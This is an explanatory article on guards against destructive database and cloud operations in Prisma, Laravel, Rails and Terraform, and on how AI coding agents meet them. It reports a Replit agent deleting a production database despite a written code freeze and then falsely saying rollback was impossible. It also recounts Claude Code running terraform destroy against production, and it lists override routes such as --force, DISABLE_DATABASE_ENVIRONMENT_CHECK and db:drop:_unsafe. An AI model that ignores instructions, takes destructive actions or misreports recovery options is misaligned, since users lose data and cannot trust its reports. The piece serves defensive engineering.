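# Guards against destructive operations in developer tools and cloud services, and how some detect AI agents

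## What a destructive-operation guard is

A destructive operation removes data or infrastructure in a way the caller cannot easily reverse, such as dropping a database table or deleting a cloud server together with its backups. Many developer tools and cloud services have guards that refuse such operations, delay them, or ask for confirmation first. Most of these guards date from when the caller was a person at a keyboard or a script written by one. AI coding agents, in which a language model chooses the commands and a program runs them, now call the same tools, often with the same permissions. A few tools have started to check whether the caller is an agent.

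An effect-side guard is a check in the tool or service that carries out an operation, rather than in the program that requests it.

### The path of a database reset

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a field to a web application. The project uses Prisma, a toolkit for working with databases in JavaScript and TypeScript, and keeps its database changes as migrations. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post on Prisma's blog, defines a migration as "a file of SQL commands that runs in order". SQL is the language programs use to work with relational databases. The agent finds that the database no longer matches the migrations and decides to start over with `prisma migrate reset`. According to Prisma's *reset* page for version 7, that command drops the database where it can, creates a new one with the same name and applies every migration again. This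 recreates the tables but does not restore the rows that were in them.

When the model requests the reset, nothing has run yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own"; it emits a structured request, and other software acts on it. For a coding agent, that software is the agent harness, the program that runs the model as an agent, passes its commands to the shell and decides which ones need approval. The harness can discard the reset before it reaches the shell, usually by name-based detection, which means judging a command dangerous from its text (a rule might match "migrate reset").

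If the harness lets the command through, the shell starts Prisma as a new process and passes it environment variables, which are named text values that developers use for settings that differ from machine to machine. Anyone who can run a command can also set a variable for it. The harness determines how long that setting lasts, and therefore whether a variable that switches off a guard does so for one command or for the rest of the session. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a shell tool for people building their own agents, keeps one shell process alive, so a variable that the model sets stays set for later commands. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, each command runs in a separate process and environment variables do not persist.

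The command doesn't name the database to reset. Prisma gets that from a connection string, a line of text holding the database's address, a user name and usually a password, in the form `postgresql://user:password@host/database`. Prisma 7 reads the string from a configuration file, which in many projects takes it from an environment variable named `DATABASE_URL`. The same command can therefore empty a scratch database on a laptop or the production database, which holds real users' live data. People also make this mistake when no AI is involved. On the support forum of Redgate, the company behind the migration tool Flyway, flywaynewbie's post *Prevent from flyaway clean and migrate based on an env variable* describes connecting a local machine to production with an account that could write, then accidentally running a project script called `db:reset` and losing all the production data. The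 script was a shorthand for four other commands, beginning with `flyway clean`. The poster wanted a check that would stop the script whenever `DATABASE_URL` pointed anywhere but the local machine.

Such a check in Prisma or Flyway is a client-side guard, meaning it runs in a tool on the caller's machine. This is a good place for a guard because the tool has access to both the operation and its target, so it can work out which tables a change would drop. It can also attempt caller detection, using environment variables and similar signs to guess whether an agent started it. But a client-side guard protects only against operations made through that tool. Madden, who argues for building safety into the tool, concedes that no tool can stop a process with the database credentials from opening a raw connection and running any command those credentials allow.

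The last guards are service-side guards, which run in the database itself or in the cloud service that hosts it and apply to every caller of the interface they cover. When Prisma connects and sends SQL statements, the database checks whether the account in the connection string has the right to run them. A read-only account gets an error when it tries to change or delete data, whichever program it uses, and flywaynewbie resolved to use such an account in future. Deleting a whole hosted database goes through the cloud provider's API, the interface it offers to programs. Two common guards there are deletion protection, a setting that makes the service refuse to delete a resource until someone turns the setting off, and delayed deletion, which takes effect only after a waiting period in which the owner can undo it. Neither covers requests made through other interfaces, so a cloud service that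 refuses to delete a database server may still pass on an SQL statement that empties every table on it.

Some harnesses also put the shell in a sandbox, a set of limits on files and network access that the operating system enforces. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe these limits as holding even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing, which an approval prompt can't offer. A sandbox gives only coarse control over databases, though. *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* (Tianzhou, 2026) points out that a sandbox detects only a network connection to port 5432, the usual port of the PostgreSQL database. It can block that connection entirely, but it can't allow queries through while stopping deletions.

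### Confirmation prompts when no person is there

The most familiar client-side guard is the confirmation prompt. The *Command Line Interface Guidelines*, an online guide for people who write command-line tools, describes the usual convention, in which a tool asks the user to type `y` or `yes` when it runs interactively and requires a flag, `-f` or `--force`, when it does not. The guide recommends stricter checks for more destructive operations. Deleting one file may not need a prompt, but deleting a directory or a remote resource usually does. Deleting a whole remote application or server should be hard to confirm by accident, so the user should have to type something like the name of what is being deleted.

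A tool can tell the two situations apart by checking whether its input comes from a terminal. A nightly script or an automated build has no terminal, so a prompt would wait forever. The guide advises that in such a non-interactive run, the tool should stop with an error that names the flag to pass. This is sound advice for scripts, because a person reads the error, thinks about it and adds the flag to a file, where colleagues can see it.

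Laravel, a PHP web framework, follows the convention. It asks for confirmation when someone runs migrations while the variable `APP_ENV` is set to `production`. On Laravel Cloud, its hosting service, the panel for running single commands cannot take typed answers, so the migration fails there. Laravel's documentation shows the resulting output, a banner reading "APPLICATION IN PRODUCTION" and the notice "Command cancelled", and says to append `--force`. That flag is an override, the general name for a flag, variable or setting that lifts a guard for an intended destructive operation. Setting `APP_ENV` to another value is a second, less obvious override. Laravel suggests doing this where the environment is not really production, which is reasonable because every environment on Laravel Cloud starts out labeled as production, but the guard cannot check whether the new label is accurate.

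Agents often run commands without a terminal, so the tool returns the error instead of showing the prompt, and the harness passes that error to the model that will write the next command. Madden quotes two such errors, "Use --force to run this command without user interaction" and one that recommends `--accept-data-loss`, and argues that an agent trying to get a successful exit code will follow the error's suggestion. He cites a public bug report in which a request about one schema field ended with 87 dropped tables, because the project's settings file pointed at production. Madden is promoting a new version of Prisma that has no reset command, and the incidents are too few to show how often agents add the flag when they should not.

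However, the argument doesn't depend on the frequency. A prompt is useful because it interrupts someone who may know a fact that the tool lacks, typically that this is the live database. When the program that requested the operation also confirms it, the confirmation adds no new information. If the model has wrongly treated the database as disposable, its use of `--force` rests on the same error.

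Some overrides protect against mistakes better than others. The guidelines suggest that a script should confirm a severe deletion with a flag such as `--confirm="name-of-thing"`. If an agent believes it is working on `shop-dev` and passes that name, but the connection string leads to `shop-production`, the command fails. The check therefore catches the wrong target without a human having to answer a prompt. This doesn't work if the error message prints the correct name, because the agent can copy it. Madden calls the older force flags "blank cheques", since the caller accepts whatever the operation destroys, and prefers an override that permits only a listed set of changes.

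Requiring a terminal doesn't guarantee that a person is answering the prompt either, because a program can attach a terminal and type `y`. Prisma's *Limitations and known issues* states that the related command `migrate dev`, which can also lead to a reset, does not support non-interactive environments. For Docker containers, its solution is to start the container with the options that attach a terminal.

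A human may still see the command earlier, if the harness asks for approval before running it. But the harness usually has only the text of the command and no information about the database it would affect. Someone approving `prisma migrate reset --force` for the tenth time that day has little information to judge it by. The UT Austin slides call the result prompt fatigue.

### The Replit deletion and its code freeze

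The checks described so far are software that can stop a command. Developers also write rules for agents in plain language, but an agent can break these, as an incident in July 2025 showed. Replit is an online platform whose agent builds and runs applications from a conversation with the user. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, had been using it for about nine days when the agent deleted his production database during a declared "code and action freeze". Nolan (2025) reported the incident in the *Fortune* article *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, which says the loss included data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

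The freeze consisted of written instructions. *Replit’s New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, from Lemkin's company SaaStr, counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters, and Tianzhou quotes a project file that forbade further changes without explicit permission. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* describes screenshots in which the agent said it ran `npm run db:push` anyway. "Push" commands change a database to match the structure recorded in the code, and they can delete data that no longer fits. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" on seeing an empty database, but an explanation that a model produces when questioned afterwards is weak evidence of why the command ran.

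The model had the instruction in its context, but no other component used it. The tool had a working connection string, and the database accepted the statements because development and live data shared a single database. SaaStr calls this the biggest problem and admits that it had never occurred to the team. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the harness allows. Such instructions may well make deletions rarer, though one incident cannot show by how much. It does show that they do not prevent every deletion.

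Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July he wrote that "the rollback did work", according to the report from *The Register* that the AI Incident Database keeps as *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). A less persistent user might have believed the agent and lost the data for good. Accounts differ on how Lemkin recovered it. *Fortune* reports that he did so manually, while heise online mentions a backup that he could import. According to heise online, the application was a demonstration and the lasting loss was about 100 hours of work.

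Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes within days, among them automatic separation of development and production databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data through a replica, a continuously updated copy that accepts no changes. In the agent's sessions, `DATABASE_URL` points to the development database, while the published application receives a different value under the same name. An agent that ran the same `db:push` today against the database Replit supplies would damage only development data. Structural changes still reach production when the user publishes, but Replit flags those that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. The separation covers the database that Replit manages, so a project that stores an outside database's credentials among its secrets would need protection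 from that database's provider.

### Four questions to ask of a guard

Guards that look alike can differ greatly in strength. Most of the difference comes from what the guard reads, where it runs, what lifts it, and who can lift it. A guard may read the command, the target, the planned change or the caller. The table compares three of the guards above on these four points.

| Guard | What it reads | Where it runs | What lifts it | Who can lift it |
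|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt before `prisma migrate reset` (version 7) | The command | Prisma's command-line tool | `--force` | Anyone who can run the command, though Prisma asks more of agents it detects |
| Laravel's production prompt | `APP_ENV`, a label for the target | Laravel's command-line tool | `--force`, or another value of `APP_ENV` | Anyone who can run the command or set the variable |
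| Replit's restriction on its agent | The caller | Replit's platform | No override for the agent; the user can switch on manual editing | The user, in Replit's database tool |

The mistakes a guard can catch depend on the information it checks. Prisma's prompt appears for both scratch and live databases, so people learn to dismiss it. Laravel's prompt appears only when the environment is labeled as production. That label is set separately from the connection string, so a machine labeled as development can still be configured to connect to the live database. Ruby on Rails reduces this risk by storing the environment label in the database itself.

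Who can override a guard mattered less when the caller was a developer, because the person who could add `--force` was also the person who was supposed to decide whether to proceed. An agent with a shell can pass any flag and set any variable, so it can override this kind of guard itself unless the harness intervenes. A setting in a cloud account is protected from the agent only if the agent's credentials don't allow it to change the setting, and many developers give the agent their own credentials.

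## Rails and the environment marker stored in the database

Ruby on Rails is a framework for building web applications in Ruby. Every Rails process runs in a named environment, usually `development`, `test` or `production`. The name comes from the variable `RAILS_ENV` and defaults to `development` if that variable is not set. Since version 5, released in 2016, Rails has also written the name into the database when it runs migrations. Commands such as `db:drop`, which deletes a database, read the stored name first and stop if it is `production`.

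### The restore requests at Heroku

Richard Schneeman, then at the hosting company Heroku, proposed the check after developers had accidentally run their automated tests against production databases. Tests usually start from an empty database, so Rails wipes the one it is connected to before running them. Schneeman wrote in his commit message that this happened infrequently but could cause large losses, and that Heroku received a "non-trivial number" of restore requests because of it. He gave no count and called the evidence anecdotal.

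The software consultancy BigBinary describes how the mistake happens. To debug a problem in production, Heroku users download the application's configuration variables to their own machines. If those variables include `DATABASE_URL`, the machine connects to the live database. Someone may then run a routine command such as `db:schema:load`, which rebuilds the tables from a file and discards their rows.

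Add-ons for Rails already offered some protection. Ruby Toolbox's *SkipTasks::Rails* page describes one that disables `db:drop`, `db:schema:load` and several other commands in every environment except development and test. This helps on a production server, but it doesn't protect the Heroku users, because their machines run in `development`.

### How the check works

Rails keeps the marker in a small key-value table called `ar_internal_metadata`, under the key `environment`. Unless a migration is being undone, Rails' *record_environment* method sets the value to the name of the environment whose settings supplied the connection. A normal deployment runs `db:migrate` on a server where `RAILS_ENV` is `production`, so the live database is marked `production`. Loading the schema file also writes a marker.

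Before `db:drop` deletes anything, it calls a method named `check_protected_environments!`. In version 8.0.2, Rails' *lib/active_record/tasks/database_tasks.rb* contains the method and a private helper, which together work as follows:

1. If the variable `DISABLE_DATABASE_ENVIRONMENT_CHECK` exists, the method returns at once and the deletion goes ahead. Ruby treats every string as true, so setting the variable to `0` or `false` switches the check off just as `1` does.
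2. Rails looks up every database in the settings for the current environment and repeats the remaining steps for each one.
3. It opens a temporary connection and reads two names. `current` is the environment of the running process, and `stored` is the marker in the database.
4. If `stored` is on the list of protected environments, Rails raises `ProtectedEnvironmentError` and the command stops.
5. If there is a marker and it differs from `current`, Rails raises `EnvironmentMismatchError` and the command stops.
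6. If the database does not exist, Rails ignores the failed connection, since there is nothing to destroy.

The list in step 4 contains only `production` by default, though a project can add other names. Step 4 ignores `current`, so Rails refuses to drop the live database even from the production server. One of Schneeman's original tests confirms this by migrating a database with `RAILS_ENV` set to `production`, preparing a test run under the same setting and checking that Rails raises the error.

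The mismatch error covers databases outside the protected list. For example, `db:drop` fails with this error if a developer runs it from their own machine on a staging database, used for trying out releases, that has the marker `staging`. The command succeeds from the staging server, which makes sense because teams rebuild staging databases on purpose.

Rails 5.0 applied the same two tests in the same order. The main difference in version 8 is the loop in step 2, which extends the check to applications that use several databases.

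If Rails expects an environment marker and finds none, it raises a third error, *ActiveRecord::NoEnvironmentInSchemaError*, whose message gives the command that writes one. However, the Rails commit that introduced the mismatch test, *Add EnvironmentMismatchError*, treats a database with no recorded migrations as unprotected, so a live database that another framework created could pass the check.

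### A development machine connected to production

Suppose a developer's machine runs in `development`, but its `DATABASE_URL` still points at the production database after a debugging session. The developer, or an agent on the same machine, runs `bin/rails db:reset` to get a clean start. That command runs `db:drop` and then `db:setup`, so the check runs first.

Rails looks up the database for `development` and connects to the live server because `DATABASE_URL` points there. It finds the marker `production`, which the last deployment wrote, so step 4 raises the error and no data is lost. BigBinary shows the output of `db:schema:load` in the same situation, beginning with "You are attempting to run a destructive action against your 'production' database."

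A check of the local `RAILS_ENV` setting would find `development` and allow the reset. The setting correctly identifies the machine as a development machine, but it doesn't show which database the command will delete.

In this example, checking the database's address would work better because it would protect the live database too. After losing production data to a `db:reset` script, flywaynewbie wanted such a check. Rails has one for `db:drop:all`, which deletes the databases for every environment. The check limits deletion to databases whose host is blank, `localhost` or `127.0.0.1`. But developers often reach production through a tunnel, a forwarded connection that makes a remote database appear at `localhost`. The address check then passes, even though the marker is still `production`.

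The error also gives the caller information that an ordinary confirmation prompt does not. An agent that mistook the database for a scratch copy now has evidence of the mistake in its context. Prisma's reset prompt appears for every database, so it provides no such evidence. The agent may still not act on the evidence, and the same message contains the override.

### The debate over storing the marker

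Some developers objected that the new table pollutes the database. In the Rails forum thread *Alternative proposal to prevent destructive actions on production databases*, one of them proposed a design without the table. Rails would compare the current connection's settings with those of the protected environments and, if they matched, ask the user whether to continue. The poster expected this to work when someone had copied production credentials into development, and when a project used `DATABASE_URL` for all its environments.

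Someone signing as Matthew replied that the project had settled the question six months earlier and had since shipped the feature. Rails would not maintain two such mechanisms, so adopting the proposal would mean removing the existing one and making everyone migrate, which would take a "specific, compelling argument".

Schneeman replied that the table is tiny, smaller than the one in which Rails already records completed migrations. He thought the comparison would miss a developer who copies the production configuration into the development section, as well as projects that use `DATABASE_URL` without listing it in `config/database.yml`, Rails's database settings file. He thought keeping the information anywhere but in the database risked mistakes, and he wanted a system that makes people "safe(r) even when you're not being careful".

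He and the poster disagree about copied credentials, and which of them is right depends on whether the machine also has the production settings. If `config/database.yml` still lists them, the comparison detects a copy in the development section. The comparison fails on a machine that never had those settings because the production server gets its address from a variable. It also fails when the two sections use different addresses or accounts for the same database. The marker avoids these problems because Rails reads it from the database it is about to change. Prisma 8 also keeps a marker in the database.

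### Deletions that the check does not cover

The check runs only where a command calls it. Rails' *activerecord/lib/active_record/railties/databases.rake* defines the database commands, and several that can destroy data leave it out.

| Command | Effect on data | Runs the check? |
|---|---|---|
| `db:drop` | Deletes the database | Yes |
| `db:reset`, `db:migrate:reset` | Deletes the database and rebuilds it | Yes, through `db:drop` |
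| `db:schema:load` | Recreates the tables and discards their rows | Yes |
| `db:truncate_all`, `db:seed:replant` | Empties every table; `db:seed:replant` then loads starter data | Yes |
| `db:migrate` | Runs the project's migrations, which may drop tables or columns | No |
| `db:rollback` | Undoes the latest migration, which may drop a table or column | No |
| `db:fixtures:load` | Replaces rows in the affected tables with sample data | No |
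| `db:drop:_unsafe` | Deletes the database | No |

The last command is an internal step that `db:drop` calls after the check passes. Anyone who knows its name can call it directly, and an agent can find the name in the Rails source code.

In `development`, `db:drop` normally deletes the test database along with the development one, but step 2 looks up only the databases for `development`. If the test entry in `config/database.yml` mistakenly pointed at production, Rails would delete that database without reading its marker. The check does read that marker when `RAILS_ENV` is `test`.

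The largest exception is deletions that don't go through these commands. A developer can open the Rails console, an interactive Ruby session inside the application, and type `User.delete_all`. An agent can send a `DROP TABLE` statement through `psql`, PostgreSQL's own client. The add-on described on Ruby Toolbox's *RailsDbGuard* page covers the console and test runs because it checks when a process connects to the database. It refuses the connection if the database belongs to a protected environment and the process runs in a different one. This also blocks harmless reads, so a developer who wants to debug against live data has to remove the add-on first. The add-on can't stop deletions through `psql`, which doesn't load the application's code.

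### Markers that no longer match the database

A backup contains every table, including `ar_internal_metadata`, so a copy of a database keeps the original's marker. makandra's *How to avoid ActiveRecord::EnvironmentMismatchError on "rails db:drop"* describes how `db:drop` stops with the mismatch error after a developer loads a staging backup into a development database, even though the copy is disposable. A copy of a production database triggers the protected-environment error instead.

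These false alarms matter because the protected-environment message names the environment but not the server or the database, so it is identical for a copy on a laptop and for the live database. Someone who overrides it on the copy every week will see nothing unusual when it appears for the live database. An agent is in a similar position if its instructions describe the override as the normal way to refresh local data.

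The opposite error, a live database without its `production` marker, is more dangerous. `db:migrate` does not run the check, but it does write the marker. Based on the code of `record_environment`, if the developer with the leftover `DATABASE_URL` runs `db:migrate` before `db:reset`, Rails replaces `production` with `development` in the live database. The reset then passes both tests, because `development` is not on the protected list and matches the environment on the developer's machine. This order of commands is quite plausible, since developers usually migrate after adding a field and try a reset when something goes wrong. A later migration from the production server would restore the marker, but it would protect the data only if it ran before the reset.

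The command `bin/rails db:environment:set` also overwrites the marker without a check. In the Rails source, the message for *ActiveRecord::EnvironmentMismatchError* gives this command as the solution. It is the right fix for a copied database, but on a shared staging database it changes the marker for everyone, so other development machines can then drop the database without an error.

### An error message that prints its own override

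Rails' *ActiveRecord::ProtectedEnvironmentError* message ends with an instruction to repeat the command with `DISABLE_DATABASE_ENVIRONMENT_CHECK=1`. This is convenient and fairly safe for a developer who has just learned that the target is production, but for an agent it has the weakness that Madden criticizes in force flags. Rails also accepts the same `1` for any database, so the override isn't tied to a specific target.

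Some developers switch the check off permanently. An add-on listed on Ruby Toolbox, `stub_protected_environments`, lets database commands run "without obstruction". Its instructions suggest installing it only for development and test, so that production keeps the protection. But Schneeman designed the check for development machines connected to the live database, and the add-on removes it there.

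PostgreSQL normally won't drop a database while other programs are connected to it, and a live application's servers usually are. This has provided some accidental protection after an override. The draft release notes for Rails 8.2 describe a change that disconnects those programs first, so that `db:reset` works without shutting down the application. The change saves time in development but makes a mistaken override more likely to drop the database.

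### Laravel's prohibited commands

Laravel 11.9, released in May 2024, added a guard that can disable destructive commands instead of asking for confirmation. Jason McCreary and Joel Clermont contributed it, according to *Preventing Destructive Commands from Running in Laravel*, a tutorial on the developer site DEV. The guard is a trait, a piece of PHP code that other classes can include, called `Prohibitable`. A command with this trait has a true-or-false setting. If the setting is true, the command prints a warning and exits, even when the caller passes `--force`.

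The guard is off until the application turns it on. Redmond, in *Prevent Destructive Commands From Running in Laravel*, gives the usual line for the application's startup code:

`DB::prohibitDestructiveCommands($this->app->isProduction());`

`DB::prohibitDestructiveCommands` originally covered four commands, `db:wipe`, `migrate:fresh`, `migrate:refresh` and `migrate:reset`, which drop all the tables or undo all the migrations. Bendig (2025) added the rollback command in *Added support in DB::prohibitDestructiveCommands to preventing destructive Rollback…*. The user alexkart objected that a rollback is sometimes needed in production to reverse a faulty release and does not always destroy anything. Another contributor replied that a project can exempt the command with one more line, `RollbackCommand::prohibit(false)`. Rails does not guard rollbacks. Neither framework checks whether a particular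 rollback would delete data.

The warning is "This command is prohibited from running in this environment", with no mention of an override. A commenter on the original Laravel pull request had written that there "should not be a way to override it". To continue, an agent has to edit the application's code or change `APP_ENV`. It may well be able to do both, but the next step is no longer in the error message. Laravel also has an agent detector, but the prohibition applies to people and agents alike.

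The guard relies on a weaker signal than Rails does. `isProduction()` checks the same environment label as the older prompt, so on a development machine with production credentials, neither guard stops `migrate:fresh` from dropping the live tables. The guard does stop the mistake that the DEV tutorial's author nearly made, typing `migrate:fresh --seed` in a terminal still connected to the production server, because the label there is `production`. The Rails marker would catch both mistakes.

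Laravel projects can check something other than that label, because `prohibit()` accepts any condition the developer chooses, as Redmond points out. A project could store a marker row in its own database and prohibit the commands whenever that row reads `production`. This would protect the live data from a mislabeled machine, and the error message would not offer an override.

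## Terraform's prevent_destroy and the DataTalks.Club deletion

Terraform, HashiCorp's infrastructure tool, creates and deletes servers, networks and hosted databases. Developers describe the infrastructure they want in text files, and Terraform calls the cloud provider's API to make the real infrastructure match. Its built-in guard against deletion is `prevent_destroy`, a setting that developers add to the description of an individual resource. In February 2026, the coding agent Claude Code ran a Terraform command that deleted the production infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses on data and machine learning. The database's description did not include `prevent_destroy`.

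### How Terraform decides what to delete

Terraform compares two records. The configuration is the set of files in which developers describe the resources they want, with one block of text for each. The state is a separate file in which Terraform records the real object that belongs to each block. A project with a single PostgreSQL database on RDS, Amazon's hosted database service, might contain this block, shortened to three settings:

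```
resource "aws_db_instance" "courses" {
  identifier     = "courses-production"
  engine         = "postgres"
  instance_class = "db.t4g.small"
}
```

The developer chooses the label `courses`, and Terraform uses it to track the database in the state, according to HashiCorp's *resource block reference*. The main commands then work as follows:

1. `terraform plan` compares the block with the state. The state has no entry for `courses` yet, so Terraform plans to create a database.
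2. `terraform apply` also makes a plan, then waits for someone to type `yes`, unless the caller passed `-auto-approve`. Terraform then creates the database through Amazon's API and adds it to the state.
3. If the developer later picks a larger `instance_class`, the next apply changes the existing database.
4. Some settings can't change on an existing object. Terraform then destroys the object and creates a replacement, which for a database normally means an empty one.
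5. If the developer deletes the block, the state still lists the database, so the next apply destroys it.
6. `terraform destroy` plans the deletion of everything in the state.

HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* gives Terraform's rules for creating, updating, replacing and deleting objects. They apply only to objects listed in the state. Firefly's *Terraform Lifecycle in Enterprise Environments* describes the state file as covering everything Terraform manages, so `terraform destroy` won't delete a database that is missing from it.

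By default, Terraform keeps its state in `terraform.tfstate` in the folder where the command runs. If someone replaces that file with another state file, running `terraform destroy` in the same folder deletes different infrastructure. A database reset that takes its target from `DATABASE_URL` has the same weakness.

### Where prevent_destroy stops a plan

To protect the database, the developer adds three lines inside its block:

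```
  lifecycle {
    prevent_destroy = true
  }
```

Terraform then returns an error for any plan that would destroy the database. It checks this during planning, before the approval prompt and before it sends Amazon any delete requests, so `-auto-approve` doesn't override the guard. One guarded resource also blocks an entire `terraform destroy`, including the deletion of unguarded resources in the same state.

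A reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Destroy command suggestion/question* confirms that `prevent_destroy` covers replacements as well as the destroy command. It probably helps people most with replacements, because the deletion is less obvious than with `terraform destroy`. Someone who edits one setting may not expect Terraform to delete the database in order to apply the change.

The error message identifies the protected block and lists two ways to continue, as shown in an example from Spacelift, which sells tools for running Terraform. The caller can disable `prevent_destroy`, or use the `-target` flag to restrict the plan to other resources, which leaves the database alone. Disabling the guard means editing a file, which is slower than repeating a command with `--force`, and in a team that reviews code changes, a colleague might notice the edit. But Terraform reads the files in the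 folder whether or not anyone has reviewed them. A coding agent routinely edits configuration files, so it can remove the setting and run the command again within seconds.

HashiCorp advises developers to use `prevent_destroy` sparingly, because it makes some configuration changes impossible to apply and stops `terraform destroy` from working. These restrictions cause the most trouble in test environments that a team tears down every night, and much less for a production database, which few teams want to delete routinely.

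### Removed blocks, other state files and the cloud console

Terraform does not record `prevent_destroy` in the state. If a developer deletes the database's whole resource block, the setting is deleted too, and the next apply destroys the database. According to the forum reply, this happens because Terraform treats the removal of a block as an explicit request to destroy that object. This makes sense when someone removes one block on purpose.

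It makes less sense when the block disappears during a cleanup of the code. Suppose an agent renames `courses` to `course_database` to make the file easier to read. The state still has an entry called `courses`, which no longer matches any block, and the new block has no entry. Under HashiCorp's rules, Terraform plans to delete the old database and create an empty one, and the guard in the renamed block protects only the new one. A developer can prevent this with a `moved` block, which records that both labels refer to the same object. Without it, someone has to read the plan to catch the deletion.

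HashiCorp's *Remove a resource from state* recommends replacing the resource block with a `removed` block to keep the database but stop managing it with Terraform. Terraform then removes the entry from the state and leaves the database running.

A different state file or configuration changes the result too. The table applies when the production database exists and its resource block, if present, contains `prevent_destroy`.

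| Does the state list the database? | Is its block in the configuration? | `terraform apply` | `terraform destroy` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Updates the database, or stops with an error if the change requires a replacement | Stops with an error |
| Yes | No | Deletes the database | Deletes the database |
| No | Yes | Tries to create a second database | Leaves the database alone |

The dangerous case, in the second row, can arise without anyone deleting a block, for example when someone copies a production state file into another project's folder. The Rails marker can't be separated from its database this way.

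`prevent_destroy` is a client-side guard, so it works only when Terraform runs. Spacelift points out that anyone with access to the AWS console, Amazon's web interface for managing cloud resources, can still delete the database there. An agent can do the same through the AWS CLI, Amazon's command-line tool. The setting doesn't affect SQL either, so a `DROP TABLE` statement runs as usual.

In *Prevent_destroy with apply*, the forum user nurhun wanted to protect critical resources from destruction "by any means" but had found that `prevent_destroy` did not always stop an apply. The reply was that only a policy in an external system can guarantee this protection, since anyone who can change the configuration can change the setting. It added that many cloud services let users protect individual resources this way. Amazon's version for databases is deletion protection.

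### What changed in 2026

For most of its history, `prevent_destroy` has accepted only the literal values `true` and `false`, because Terraform reads lifecycle settings while it works out the order of operations, before it can evaluate variables. Teams that use one shared block for test and production databases therefore have to guard both or neither.

OpenTofu, an open-source tool that split from Terraform in 2023, lifted this restriction in version 1.12, released on 14 May 2026. InfoQ's *OpenTofu 1.12* (2026) calls it "The Feature Terraform Never Shipped". According to OpenTofu's announcement of the test version, a shared module can now refuse deletion by default and let the caller turn the guard off for a development environment. This should encourage teams to guard production databases that they previously left open, but it can also make the guard easier to override. OpenTofu accepts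 variables on the command line, so if a project lets one of them control the guard, an agent can turn the guard off for a single command without editing any file.

The same release added another setting, `destroy = false`, which lets the plan proceed without destroying the resource. OpenTofu's *Resource Behavior* calls this forgetting the resource. When someone runs `tofu destroy`, OpenTofu removes the database from the state, leaves the real one running and exits with an error code. Unlike `prevent_destroy`, this setting is stored in the state once applied, so it still protects the database after someone deletes the whole block. To remove the protection, a developer has to set `destroy` back to `true`, delete that line but keep the block, or write a `removed` block that specifies destruction.

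Terraform gained a setting with the same name in version 1.16.0, which HashiCorp (2026) released on 26 August. It may be weaker than OpenTofu's. According to HashiCorp's current reference, the only lifecycle rule that Terraform explicitly records in the state is `create_before_destroy`, which controls the order of replacements. If that is right, deleting the block would remove the protection of `destroy = false` as well. The changelog for 1.16.0 doesn't cover this, so a team that depends on the setting should test it on a disposable resource first.

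Terraform's rules for `prevent_destroy` have stayed the same. Releasebot's *Terraform Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects HashiCorp's announcements, lists two fixes to `destroy = false` between version 1.16.0 and version 1.17.2 of 11 November, but no change to `prevent_destroy`. Version 1.17 made Terraform Policy generally available, which checks plans against rules kept in separate files, so a rule could still apply after a resource's block is removed. On a developer's own machine, however, the caller names the policy files with a flag and can leave the flag out.

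### How the agent came to run the destroy command

Alexey Grigorev, who founded DataTalks.Club and teaches Terraform in its courses, described the deletion in detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. Fortune (2026), which reported the deletion on 18 March, attributes it to a setup mistake on a new laptop that caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. That mistake started the trouble, but by Grigorev's account it could not have deleted the database by itself.

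On the evening of 26 February, Grigorev was moving the website of a second project, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon's cloud. He added it to the Terraform setup that already managed the DataTalks.Club course platform, so both could share one private network. Claude Code advised him to keep the projects separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Grigorev let the agent run `terraform plan` and `terraform apply`, and noticed a long list of resources to create. He later said in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, that he had expected five or six and saw about a hundred. The state file was still on his old computer, but he had assumed it was in S3, Amazon's file storage, where any machine could read it. With an empty state, Terraform planned to build the whole platform again. Grigorev was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission checks, so the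 apply began while he was still reading the list. He cancelled it after Terraform had created some duplicates.

At this point the Terraform state on the laptop could not have included the production database, so `terraform destroy` would have removed only duplicates. Grigorev instead asked the agent to find the new resources with the AWS CLI and delete those. He told Rootly that he had also told the agent to leave production alone and to show him the list before deleting anything.

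While the agent worked, he archived the Terraform folder on his old computer, including the real state file, and copied the archive to the laptop. He pointed the agent to it so the agent could compare the old resources with the new ones. He did not notice that the agent then unpacked the archive and replaced the current state with the older one. From then on, the state in the working folder listed the production infrastructure.

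The agent had trouble deleting some duplicates one at a time and proposed `terraform destroy`. In his post, Grigorev quotes it as saying that this "would be cleaner and simpler than through AWS CLI", since Terraform had created the resources. In the interview, the agent makes the proposal more casually and calls the one-by-one deletion boring, so neither version is necessarily word for word. Grigorev writes that the suggestion looked logical and he didn't stop the command, while Rootly says he approved it. In both accounts, he saw the command and believed it would remove only duplicates.

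The agent's reasoning had been correct a few minutes earlier, before the state changed. Someone watching the commands would have seen nothing wrong with `terraform destroy`, because the new target was in a file that the command didn't mention. A list of the resources due for deletion could have revealed the mistake, but according to Grigorev's timeline, the command ran with automatic approval, so Terraform did not wait for anyone to read the list.

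### What DataTalks.Club lost and recovered

At about 11 pm the course platform went down. Terraform had deleted the database, the private network, the cluster that ran the application's containers, the load balancers and the bastion host, the machine administrators use to reach a private network. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Development and production shared one Terraform state, so a single command affected both.

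Grigorev expected to restore the backup that Amazon made every night at 2 am. RDS still showed that the backup had run, but he could not open it. Amazon's support staff later told him that the API request had explicitly specified deleting everything, and the automated backups had been deleted with the database. He had never tested the full restore process.

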